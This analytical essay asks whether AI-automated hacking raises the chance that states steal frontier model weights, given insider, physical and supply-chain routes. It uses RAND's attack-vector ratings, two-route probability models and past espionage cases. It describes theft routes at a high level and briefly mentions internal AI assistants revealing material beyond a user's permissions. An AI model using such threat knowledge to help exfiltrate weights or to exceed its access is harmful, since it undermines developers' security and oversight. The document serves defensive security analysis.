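# Whether AI cyber advances matter if states steal model weights through insiders and physical access

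## Model weights, the states that might steal them, and the routes they could take

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can have a trillion of them, and they encode nearly everything the model can do. They are stored in a file, usually with copies on many servers. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model, and the company that trained it may never find out.

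Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level, have to protect their model weights from criminals, competitors and states. States are much harder to keep out than the others. Breaking into a well-defended network used to take a team of skilled people, but AI models now do a growing share of that work, which suggests that states will find weights easier to steal. Some people think this mostly doesn't follow, because a state that badly wanted the weights would bribe or threaten an employee, send someone into the building or tamper with equipment before delivery, and better hacking software changes little about any of these methods. Whether they are right depends on what a thief has to take and how a state could get access to it.

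### What a copy is worth

Much of the debate rests on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study for which the American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND singled out the weights because they cost much more to make than to use. Making them takes vast computing power, data and many engineering tricks. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief would also want the architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but RAND thinks someone with the weights might be able to work it out.

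The developer's safeguards stay behind when the file leaves. As Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, a company can watch what customers do with a model on its own servers but has no view of a copy elsewhere, and a thief can train away a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests. Rodriguez asked whether the next generation of models wouldn't soon make the stolen one obsolete. Nevo's answer was that it depends on the use. A state competing for economic advantage loses some of the value as its copy ages, though Nevo thought a theft might still be worth years of progress. Someone who wants to do one terrible thing with the model doesn't care that a better one exists. If ageing does matter, a state should prefer access that lasts, so that it can take the next model too. A spy who keeps the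 job offers that. (So, admittedly, does well-hidden malware.)

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares model weights with the know-how that goes into training, which is also worth stealing from a frontier developer. A stolen training method helps a state build many models, provided it has the chips and the engineers, while a stolen weight file works at once, with no further research. Know-how sits in code, documents and people's heads and can get out in a conversation at a party, whereas a company can in principle keep its weights in a few guarded places.

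Foreign organisations almost certainly want what these models can do. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said China-based AI companies were distilling American frontier models, which means collecting a model's outputs and training another model on them. This is evidence of demand for the models' capabilities, but not of attempts to steal the weights. It could even be read as evidence against such attempts, since a company that gets enough from the outputs has less need of the weights.

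### A terabyte, and the people around it

The size of the file determines how a thief can exfiltrate it, or move it out of the owner's control. A model with one trillion parameters (here, another word for weights), stored at one byte each, would fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second. Transfer time grows in proportion to file size, so ten terabytes would take about 22 hours at the higher speed and more than three years at the lower one.

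A terabyte also fits on a pocket-sized drive. Someone who can attach one to the right machine and walk out with it isn't limited by the speed of the company's outside connection.

RAND says the size of model weights helps the defender, because a huge copy is easier to notice than a small one. It contrasts the weights with the architecture, which an engineer can memorize. Size helps only if the defender limits the rate of outgoing data, because a terabyte can be copied out in a few hours at ordinary data-centre speeds.

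RAND lists five settings in which a company has to protect weights: training, research, the company's own internal use, the public online service, and installations where another organisation runs the model on its own premises. Each setting has its own staff. Researchers retrain and probe the model, and engineers make it run faster. Technicians look after the machines, and where the developer rents its computers, those technicians work for a cloud company. Suppliers provide the chips, servers, software and cooling, and RAND would have a well-protected company check even its air conditioners. Most of these people never need to read the whole file, and many could not open it, but technicians who cannot read the weights still have physical access to the computers that hold them.

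Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation to show that a leak can be likely even when each employee is highly trusted. Suppose that 50 employees can read the full weights and that the chief executive is 98% sure of each one. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so a leak is more likely than not. The result depends on the 98% figure, which nobody has measured. With 99.9% confidence in each person, the chance of no leak is 95%. The calculation also treats the 50 employees as independent, although a foreign intelligence service would pick out the weakest. The risk still grows with each person who has access, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether a developer could cut the number of people with access to the low tens.

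### Four routes to the file

*Remote intrusion* means breaking into computers over a network, with nobody near the target and no insider knowingly helping. It includes tricking an employee into typing a password on a fake page. *AI-automated intrusion* is remote intrusion in which AI models do most of the work of finding flaws, breaking in and moving through the network.

An *insider* is a person with authorised access who misuses it. A state can recruit one with persuasion or money, coerce one with threats, or plant one by getting one of its own agents hired.

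*Close access* covers operations that need a person or device physically near the target's people, premises or equipment. *Supply-chain interdiction* means intercepting equipment on its way to the target and altering it before delivery. The common term "supply-chain attack" is broader because it also includes poisoned software updates, which hackers can arrange remotely.

Real operations can mix the four. An insider may do no more than plug in a device that lets hackers abroad do the rest.

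### RAND's scales and ratings

RAND's framework lists 38 attack vectors (specific ways of getting closer to the weights) in nine categories, and includes a scale of attackers and a matching scale of defences. The attacker scale runs from OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for operational capacity.

| Class | Typical attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
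| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far less money and skill but much more access |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people from several trades, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers |
| OC5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

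OC4 covers human intelligence and physical operations as well as hacking, so the scale measures more than computer skills. According to RAND, the top states can each mount more than 100 operations a year at OC4, but only a handful at OC5. A state would therefore mount an OC5 operation to steal weights only if it ranked the theft among its few most important secret projects.

RAND grades defences from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5, and a system at each level should be able to stop the attacker class with the same number. RAND was more cautious about SL5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations, and judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach that level.

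The experts estimated how likely a single operation using each vector would be to succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The table below lists every human, physical and supply-chain vector and the main remote ones. A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about.

| Group | Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
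|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | Known flaws in software that the target has not updated | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Remote | Reported flaws without a full fix | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Remote | Finding and using individual zero-days | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Remote | Access to zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Remote | Social engineering (tricking staff) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Remote | Expanding access once inside | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Human | Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
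| Human | Extortion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Human | Candidate placement (planting an employee) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Human | Leverage over the organisation | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Human | Access that the organisation itself approves | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Physical | Direct access to sensitive systems | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Physical | Planting portable devices | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Physical | Access to devices in other locations | 3 | 4 | 5 |
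| Physical | Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Physical | Defeating physical hardware security | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Physical | Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical | Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment the target uses | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Supply chain | Code and infrastructure built into the target's software | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Supply chain | Vendors with access to information | 2 | 3 | 4 |

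All five human vectors score 5 at OC5, but so do all four ways of exploiting software flaws, so the OC5 scores alone don't show that the human routes are decisive. At OC4, the remote vectors in the table score higher than the human ones. The human and physical routes stand out in how much they depend on state backing. RAND counts eight vectors that are probably infeasible up to OC3 and become feasible above it, and five of those eight, including planting an employee, are human or physical.

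RAND's supply-chain category combines hardware with software and services, so the experts' score of 5 for "services and equipment" does not mean they gave intercepting a server on its way to a data centre an 80% chance.

The hypothetical victim matters even more. RAND told its experts to imagine an average technology company with SL1 protection, the kind anybody can buy. If a vector was aimed at a particular defence, they had to assume that defence was in place. Getting into a network with no outside connection is such a vector, and it scored only 2 at OC4 and 4 at OC5. So most of the ratings describe how open each route is before a company has done anything special to close it. People who stress the human routes need to know which route would stay open longest once a company started closing them, and the ratings don't measure that. RAND also counted an attack as a success if it brought the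 thief one step nearer to the weights, even if the thief never obtained them.

RAND's numbers are rounded summaries of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Their opinions varied relatively little on the digital vectors but widely on the human, physical and supply-chain ones, and only two of the 32 interviewees specialized in insider threats. Still, the experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and many of those with a national-security background said the public never hears of the vast majority of advanced state operations. In later RAND work by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 20 experts also rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker. However, they were rating the theft of ideas, which an employee can memorize, unlike model weights.

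The ratings are also from 2024. RAND put an asterisk on the vectors it expected to change very rapidly, including social engineering and password cracking. The asterisks are a poor guide to what AI would change, because finding zero-days didn't get one and AI models have since become very good at finding flaws in software. The lack of asterisks in the human, physical and supply-chain categories is therefore only weak evidence that AI leaves those routes much as they were.

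### Why one strong defence is not enough

RAND warned that extra investment against one category of attack "does not compensate for gaps" in another. Each category can be a separate route to the same weights. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 50% chance of stealing the weights through an insider and an independent 50% chance of stealing them over the network. Its chance of succeeding by at least one route is 75%. Perfect network security would reduce that only to 50%, because the insider route would remain.

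The same sum also works in the attacker's favour. If AI raises the chance over the network from 50% to 90%, the total goes from 75% to 95%, which is a large change. Start instead with an insider route that works 95% of the time, and the same improvement in hacking moves the total only from 97.5% to 99.5%. An open human route therefore limits what network defence can achieve, but it makes better hacking irrelevant only if it was close to certain to begin with. (And the paths are not always separate, since one can open another.)

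A company at SL3 could still lose its weights to an insider working for a state. RAND designed SL3 to stop OC3 attackers, including insiders, but by "insider" at that level it meant a disgruntled employee, or a senior researcher acting alone, with good access and few resources. An employee whom a foreign intelligence service recruits, trains, pays and equips is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation. The experts thought this backing mattered, and scored planting an employee 1 at OC3, 3 at OC4 and 5 at OC5.

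Some SL3 measures would still hinder such a person. For example, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them works the same no matter who uses it. But RAND doesn't include occasional tests of employees' integrity or the vetting of investors until SL4, or supervised access for everyone until SL5.

### Where developers stand in 2026

The most recent estimate puts OpenAI and Anthropic at about security level 3 (SL3) on RAND's scale. It comes from a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of the two companies. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper both companies were at or just below that level. Another account of the same story, Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*,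 puts them below it. Two unnamed people are thin evidence for the estimate, and RAND itself says it is difficult and even controversial to decide which level a real system meets.

Other judgements agree, however. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from earlier in 2026, rates frontier developers at roughly SL3 and lists recent lapses at Anthropic, including one in which outsiders reached an unreleased model through a contractor's access (which is not the same as taking its weights). It also credits Anthropic with a few measures like those RAND expects at SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run. An older assessment, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most laboratories at SL2 to SL3 and estimated that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development. If both are roughly right, developers have moved up about half a level, while the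 models they guard have become far more capable.

A company at SL3 is exposed to states on all four routes, including remote intrusion, because RAND did not design that level to withstand even a standard state hacking operation. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 specialists and officials, concluded that frontier developers face threats from states beyond what any single company can handle. The paper discloses that several of its authors have a conflict of interest because they work for a firm that sells security services to those developers. However, the experts ranked highest in importance a national strategy to deter other governments from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, which a security firm could not sell.

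## The argument that AI-automated hacking changes little

A developer at SL3 is vulnerable to states through all four routes, and AI is quickly improving one of them. One argument holds that this improvement matters little.

1. A top state that badly wants guarded weights will succeed or fail mainly through insiders, close access or interdiction.
2. AI-automated intrusion does little for those routes.
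3. So AI-automated intrusion does little to the chance that the state gets the weights.

Premise 2 is easy to believe if it is read as a claim only about hacking. Software that finds flaws in a server doesn't befriend an engineer who has debts, carry a drive past a guard or open a crate in a warehouse. But AI might help a spy service in other ways, such as by identifying the engineer with debts, so someone can accept all three lines of the argument and still think that AI makes theft much more likely.

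The word "mainly" in premise 1 is a bigger problem, because it makes the premise too weak to support the conclusion. Suppose a state has a 60% chance of getting the weights through people and a 20% chance of getting them over the network. The human routes are three times as promising, which is surely enough for "mainly". If AI tripled the network figure without helping the state's recruiters at all, the state's overall chance would still rise from 68% to 84% (treating the routes as independent). Both premises would be true and the conclusion false. The argument works only if premise 1 means that the network would add little to the state's chances even after AI had improved network attacks.

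### Who puts people first

People who hold parts of this argument are easier to find than people who hold all of it. Worry about insiders at AI companies is older than worry about AI hackers. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) described spies and disloyal employees as a new problem for companies that were hiring fast. The Justice Department had just charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. A few months later, The Washington Times (2024) reported that investigators from the firm Gladstone AI had found minimal security at AI companies and people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision. Gladstone's Edouard Harris passed on an insider's story about a security official at one laboratory who seemed to know little about technology theft by China. That story is third-hand, and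 a company that careless about spies was probably careless about its network too.

Nevo's calculation about 50 trusted employees supports premise 1, since it implies that a leak is likely even without hacking. But Nevo also told Rodriguez and Harris that unknown software flaws are the "bread and butter" of attacks, and that the software and hardware used for machine learning are "shockingly insecure", more so than other computer infrastructure. Nevo is therefore worried about every route, and has not said that the human ones decide the outcome.

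People who have worked in intelligence seem to take the physical routes more seriously. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some experts with a traditional cybersecurity background doubted whether advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. The intelligence experts may know of operations that the others don't, or each group may recommend what it was trained to do.

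### What the experts said about stealing ideas

The same RAND study, on the theft of know-how, contains the strongest expert support for giving priority to threats that work through people. Ten of its 20 experts met at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten took part remotely. They gave a yes-or-no judgment on whether each method of attack was feasible for each class of attacker, and the researchers converted the totals into scores from 1 to 5. Human-intelligence threats scored high at every attacker level, and the experts at the workshop consistently named them the top priority. Three of the 20 experts specialized in human-intelligence attacks.

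The high rating even for OC1, the amateur with $1,000, is surprising, because the experts RAND asked about model weights in 2024 gave bribery and extortion the lowest score for both OC1 and OC2.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the amateur is trying to take. An amateur can't bribe an engineer to copy a frontier model for $1,000, but can sit next to one at a conference dinner. For ideas, the human threats include speakers who give away too much in a presentation and former staff who carry a technique to their next job without realising that it was secret. None of these people can pass on a terabyte by talking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, six of them new since the study of weights, and they added the six primarily because people can communicate ideas. They also say that some channels that work for a few lines of code or a diagram, such as watching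 a screen through a window, would be impractical for a full set of weights. (Some of the difference may come from the method, since the two studies used different panels and collected the ratings differently.)

The finding partly carries over. The other 38 vectors come from the study of weights, and a recruited engineer with permission to handle the file threatens both kinds of secret. Loose talk can also help a weight thief indirectly, though the thief would still need some way to move the file. An employee could reveal in conversation which machines hold a copy and who watches the alarms, and RAND recommends that a company at SL4 treat the details of its weight security as sensitive.

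The experts thought that ideas could also leak through technical weaknesses, not only through people. They judged exposed passwords, badly configured systems and poisoned software components to be within reach of every class of attacker, and an attacker can exploit all of these from another country. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that cyber controls alone are insufficient, which is well supported but much weaker than premise 1.

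### Hackers who can already get in, and weights they can never reach

People who think AI hacking changes little may be making either of two different assumptions. One is that top states can already break into any connected network they care enough about, so AI adds nothing to what they can do. The other is that the developer has isolated the weights from outside networks, so no amount of remote hacking skill can reach them.

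The "already in" version has a fair amount of support. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a state can "cheat" to get unknown flaws. According to Nevo, Chinese regulations require any researcher or organisation with a footprint in China to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hackers, and severely punish those who tell almost anyone else. A capable attacker can also break into the channels through which people report flaws to software companies, and so get a steady supply of other people's discoveries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2017 RAND estimate that an average of 6.9 years passes between an attacker's developer finding such a flaw and an outsider disclosing it. RAND thought in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state.

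In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks said the main cybersecurity worry about models like Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, is that they make it much easier for non-state attackers to take down critical infrastructure. That fits the idea that AI helps the most skilled attackers least. But Hendrycks was talking about power plants and water systems, many of which run on antiquated software, and a state that can shut down a water plant can't necessarily copy a terabyte of model weights from a frontier developer.

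The "already in" argument also assumes that ability is the only thing a state might lack. Nevo noted that the Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds operation controlled each of more than 200 intrusions by hand. If the most capable states can mount only a handful of top-priority operations a year, AI that replaces some of the hackers could matter a great deal even if it gives those states no new abilities.

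The clearest support for the "sealed off" version is a scenario in which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company at the highest security level. The company divides its secrets between compartments that share no network, staff or suppliers. A hacker who took over every computer in one compartment would learn nothing about the others, however good the hacking was. For each further compartment, the state would have to recruit or coerce someone who worked there, or get into the building. This closely matches premise 1, but the company is invented and its secrets are ideas rather than model weights.

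Isolated networks can still be breached, as RAND's score of 4 for top-priority operations against them suggests. Known malware has reached such networks on USB drives, but someone has to carry the drive in, knowingly or not, so even breaches of isolated networks tend to require a person.

These two pictures can't both be true of the same copy of the weights. "Already in" also conflicts with premise 1, because a state that can take the weights over the network whenever it likes doesn't depend on insiders. "Already in" leads to the same conclusion without that premise. Someone who says both that hackers can always get in and that insiders determine whether the theft succeeds must be thinking of different systems or different years.

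The best defence depends on whether states already have network access to the weights. If they do, vetting staff and guarding doors will achieve little until the developer cuts that access. If the weights are isolated from outside networks, the developer should spend any further money on securing staff, buildings and deliveries, because more network defence would add little.

Estimates that put leading developers at about SL3 suggest that the situation in 2026 is closer to "already in". Sealing off the weights is also difficult. Even at SL5, RAND exempts weights in production use from complete isolation, because customers have to be able to reach the systems that run the model. RAND said that protecting those copies would take further research, and recommended developing special hardware for it. A thief needs only one copy, so isolating one does little good if the same weights are on connected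 servers elsewhere.

A developer whose network is connected but well defended falls between these two cases. A state's hackers usually fail against it today but might succeed with better tools, so neither version of the argument applies. A company now at SL3 would probably have to pass through a similar stage on its way to SL5, so the argument would be weakest just when the company had started to take the threat from states seriously.

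### A model with two routes

A formula generalises the earlier sum for two separate routes. Let *h* be the chance that a state gets the weights by the human and physical routes taken together, and *r* the chance that it gets them by remote intrusion. The developer keeps the weights only if both fail, so the state's overall chance is

P = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − r).

Suppose AI-automated intrusion raises *r* from 0.2 to 0.6, a large improvement, and leaves *h* alone.

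| Chance by human and physical routes (h) | P when r = 0.2 | P when r = 0.6 | Rise in P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The same improvement in hacking raises P 18 times as much in the bottom row as in the top one. In general, the rise in P equals (1 − *h*) multiplied by the rise in *r*, so it is small if *h* is close to 1 or if *r* hardly changes. The strong form of premise 1 requires *h* to be close to 1. The "already in" and "sealed off" versions both imply that *r* hardly changes, because it is already near 1 in the first and stays near 0 in the second. If AI raises *r* only from 0.95 to 0.99, or from 0.01 to 0.03, P rises by at most four percentage points whatever *h* is.

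If "little" means at most five percentage points and AI raises *r* by 0.4, *h* must be at least 0.875 for the argument to work without help from either version. At an *h* of 0.7, the rise would be 12 points. RAND's scores of 4 and 5 for bribery by states don't establish an *h* as high as 0.875, because they describe one step towards the weights at a company with only basic security. The chance of getting the whole file from a better-guarded company must be lower, and nobody has measured how much lower.

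Better hacking halves the developer's chance of keeping the weights in every row of the table, from 4% to 2%, from 32% to 16% and from 72% to 36%. A developer in the top row would almost certainly have lost the weights anyway, so the change matters little to it. A developer in the bottom row has presumably spent years on vetting, guards and hardware checks to get *h* down to 0.1, and better hacking halves the benefit of that work. The argument therefore fits a company with poor human defences much better than one that has strengthened them, as the argument's proponents advise.

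### What the model assumes

The formula treats the two routes as independent, but they may not be. A careless company is likely to be weak on both, in which case many of the thefts that AI makes possible would be from companies that would have lost their weights to an insider anyway. This supports the argument that AI-automated hacking changes little. But a recruited employee who can't copy the file and a hacker who can't get into the network may succeed together, which weakens the argument and which the formula doesn't account for. The relevant evidence is past state thefts, especially those in which someone on site let remote operators in.

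The argument also assumes a single attacker. Suppose one state has an *h* of 0.95 and another, with few spies near the developer, has an *h* of 0.1. If *r* is 0.2 for both, an average of 1.24 states get the weights. If *r* is 0.6, the average is 1.62, and nearly all of the increase comes from the state with few spies. How much this matters depends on whether one theft is already as bad as two, and on how many states have hackers but lack a network of recruiters. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, considers attackers less capable than the leading states and concedes that many of them might become able to steal from AI companies if AI favoured attack very strongly over defence. Banerjee thinks this very unlikely and worries more about states, because theft by a state would be worse. That is a reason to set criminals aside, but it doesn't address the risk that a second or third state also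 steals the weights.

The most doubtful assumption is that AI does not affect *h*. Jeffrey Ladish, who gave the talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, runs an organisation that studies AI's progress in hacking, deception and persuasion, and the last two are skills used to recruit insiders. Evidence on whether AI helps intelligence services choose and approach people bears directly on *h*.

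The use of AI inside the companies does too. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, security staff at frontier developers are increasingly concerned that internal AI tools such as coding assistants may show employees material they have no permission to see, because the assistant has wider access than the person asking. An assistant is very unlikely to hand over a terabyte of weights, but it might tell a junior insider where they are. AI that monitors employees for odd behaviour could push *h* the other way.

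Even a moderate change in *h* would matter. If AI raised *h* from 0.6 to 0.8 but did not help hackers, leaving *r* at 0.2, P would rise from 0.68 to 0.84, the same increase that came from tripling *r*.

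## What past state thefts show about the routes taken

Nobody has measured how likely a state is to get a developer's weights through people or over the network. The nearest substitute is the record of how states stole other secrets they badly wanted. If premise 1 is right, they should have got most of the well-guarded ones through insiders. They did get some of the most famous that way, but hackers have also stolen important secrets, sometimes taking more data than a set of model weights contains.

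### Seven well-known thefts

| Secret | How it got out | How well the owner guarded it | State involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the plutonium bomb, 1944–45 | Physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, at the Los Alamos laboratory | Fences, armed guards, censored mail | Both passed secrets to the Soviet Union |
| NSA files, 2013 | Edward Snowden, a contractor | Classified networks, but wide access for administrators | No evidence that a state directed it; the files went to journalists |
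| CIA hacking tools, 2016 | Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer | A network with no internet connection, but lax rules for staff | No evidence that a state directed it; the tools went to WikiLeaks |
| Micron's memory-chip designs, charges in 2018 | Former employees, according to US prosecutors | Company access controls and confidentiality agreements | Disputed; a US judge acquitted a state-backed Chinese company in 2024 |
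| F-35 fighter design data, from 2007 | Hackers in the project's computer systems | Connected systems, with the most sensitive data offline | US officials suspected China |
| US personnel and vetting files, found in 2015 | Hackers using a contractor's stolen password | Poorly | US officials blamed China |
| Emails and documents of US agencies and companies, found in 2020 | Hackers who hid code in an update to SolarWinds software | Varied, and mostly unclassified | The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service |

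The Soviet theft of the atomic bomb design is the best example of a state getting a closely guarded secret through people. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, which exploded in 1949, was close to a copy. But the case can't show whether people are a better route than hacking, because there was no computer network to break into in 1945. A physicist could also carry much of the design in memory, which nobody can do with a terabyte of weights. And the Soviet Union didn't have to persuade Fuchs, because he offered his help.

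The CIA case is closer to weight theft, because Schulte took bulk data. An internal CIA review in 2017 put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. A hacker abroad could hardly have copied that much from a network with no internet connection, so the theft fits premise 1. But the reviewers found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective control over portable drives, which left its tools much less protected against its own programmers than against outsiders.

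Nobody has shown that Schulte or Snowden was working for a state. Their cases show that one insider can take a great deal from an isolated network, but they don't show that a state can find such an insider when it wants one.

The hackers mostly hit systems that were easier to reach. The agency that held the personnel files had ignored warnings from its own inspector general. In 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers had copied several terabytes of F-35 data, but that the most sensitive material was on computers with no internet connection. There is no public evidence that the SolarWinds hackers reached classified networks.

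So states seem to hack when the data is on a connected network and to need a person when it isn't, though there are exceptions. CSIS, a Washington think tank, keeps a list of reported Chinese espionage against the United States. According to that list, hackers took nuclear weapons test and design data from a naval weapons station in 2003 and classified information about the F-35 in 2012. The list also includes a 2007 hack of Los Alamos, where Fuchs and Hall worked. The entries are only a line or two long, so it's hard to tell how well the data was protected.

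The list also shows that large size has not prevented theft over a network. In 2006, by CSIS's account, hackers downloaded 10 to 20 terabytes from the Defense Department's unclassified network. In 2018, hackers took 614 gigabytes about a submarine-launched missile from a Navy contractor. A one-terabyte set of weights falls between the two. The stolen data presumably consisted of many files taken gradually, but a developer that doesn't limit outgoing traffic has little reason to rely on file size for protection.

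For a company that keeps its weights on connected servers, the theft of F-35 data is a better guide than the theft of atomic bomb secrets. Premise 1 best fits past cases where the owner had cut the secret off from outside networks, and frontier developers have not done that for every copy of their weights.

### Counting cases

Seven famous cases prove little, since anyone could pick a different seven. Larger counts differ on which route matters more, partly because they include different things.

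CSIS lists 224 publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage, which the Lithuanian research centre EESC dates to between 2000 and 2023. Of the cases where CSIS could identify the actor and the intent, 46% involved cyber espionage, usually by hackers with state ties. CSIS calls hacking China's "preferred mode of espionage".

Many of the other 54% of cases involve employees with trade secrets, but others involve professors who hid Chinese funding or agents who harassed people wanted in China, so the 54% can't all be counted as insider theft. Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. In 2008 Chinese officials put spyware on the US commerce secretary's laptop during a trade mission, a hack that required somebody near the laptop.

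The entries also vary widely in scale. One concerns an employee who stole secrets about paint, and another a campaign against the email systems of more than 30,000 organisations. Counting victims instead of incidents would make hacking look far more dominant.

CSIS, however, excludes more than 1,200 lawsuits in which US companies accused Chinese entities of stealing intellectual property. If all of them belonged on the list and none involved hacking, the cyber share would fall from 46% to about 7%. That assumption is extreme, and many of the lawsuits may have nothing to do with a government, but it shows that the percentage depends heavily on which cases CSIS counts.

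The total also depends on the definition. An earlier edition, CSIS's *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), listed 152 instances. The later one lists 72 more and gives more attention to covert influence operations, so the increase doesn't mean that theft grew by half. CSIS warns that a rise in reported cases could reflect more spying or a greater willingness to blame China in public.

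Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report for the think tank ITIF, calls insiders the "most damaging vector" of Chinese economic espionage. This doesn't contradict CSIS, because hackers could commit more of the thefts while insiders commit the worse ones. Tromblay's ranking is a judgement that the available figures can neither confirm nor refute, because damage is even harder to count than incidents, and CSIS says nobody can measure the long-term cost precisely.

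The most detailed figures on human spies come from a research centre in the US Defense Department. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses press accounts, books and other open sources to study 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Most had been convicted, but the study also includes people who defected, died before trial or received immunity, if the evidence against them was clear.

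Sixty-seven of the 209 began in 1990 or later. Three-quarters of these passed on information before anyone stopped them, which suggests that an insider who tries will probably succeed. But the study also included leaks and export offences, and few cases involved anything like a terabyte file under special protection.

How the 67 started spying matters more for premise 1. Sixty percent volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited about 24%, and family or friends recruited the rest. Foreign services therefore recruited roughly 16 Americans in 26 years, which is a low rate for a state that wants one company's weights this year. The state can also accept a volunteer, as the Soviet Union did with Fuchs and Hall, but it can't count on finding one at the right company.

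The true number of recruits must be higher, because some were never caught and Herbig studied only US citizens. Frontier developers also employ many foreign nationals, and leaving them out of a study excludes many of the people China has relied on. CSIS attributes 41% of its classifiable cases to private Chinese citizens and only 10% to people who weren't Chinese, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited.

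Herbig's figures can't show how often states steal through people rather than networks, because the database excludes foreign hackers. But in 2017, before AI models could do any serious hacking, Herbig wrote that governments' ability to steal directly across networks was "threatening to make spies obsolete".

### The thefts that nobody sees

All these figures leave out thefts that never became public, which may differ from those that did. If states committed 100 thefts through insiders and 100 over networks, and 30 of the insider thefts but only 10 of the network thefts became public, the public record would contain three insider thefts for every network theft. If the chances of exposure were reversed, it would contain three network thefts for every insider theft.

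Court records almost certainly make insiders look more common than they are, because insiders usually live where police can arrest them, while foreign hackers can work from government offices in Beijing or Moscow. The US Justice Department charged five Chinese military hackers in 2014 and has never been able to put any of them on trial. The officers who run human spies also usually stay out of reach. Yanjun Xu, whom a jury convicted in 2021 of trying to steal aviation secrets by courting engineers, was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial.

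Press reports, by contrast, may overstate hacking relative to insider theft. Security firms profit from finding hackers and like to publicise what they find, and many of the hacking entries on the CSIS list come from such firms. A company that suspects an employee can dismiss the person quietly. It may not know whether a foreign state was involved, and it has little reason to tell investors that it employed a spy.

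Even important spies can be missing from court records. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, because the evidence came from Soviet cables that American codebreakers had secretly decrypted. The public learned of Hall's role only in the 1990s, when the US government released the cables. A count of convictions would therefore miss one of the two best-known atomic spies at Los Alamos.

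The most visible insider thefts are a poor sample of what a state would do. Snowden and Schulte took secrets in order to publish them, so everybody found out, whereas a state that steals a secret normally keeps quiet. After Schulte took the CIA's hacking tools, the agency's reviewers wrote that if a state had taken them instead and not published them, the CIA might still not have known about the theft.

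Thefts can also take many years to become public. Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer whom the Justice Department charged in 2008, had been acting on Chinese orders since at least 1979, according to prosecutors. Hackers entered the Starwood hotel chain's systems in 2014, and the public learned of it in 2018. Herbig added 36 people to the database between the 2008 and 2017 reports, and some of them had begun spying long before 2008. Counts of thefts for the most recent years will therefore tend to be too low, and those are the only years in which frontier AI models have existed.

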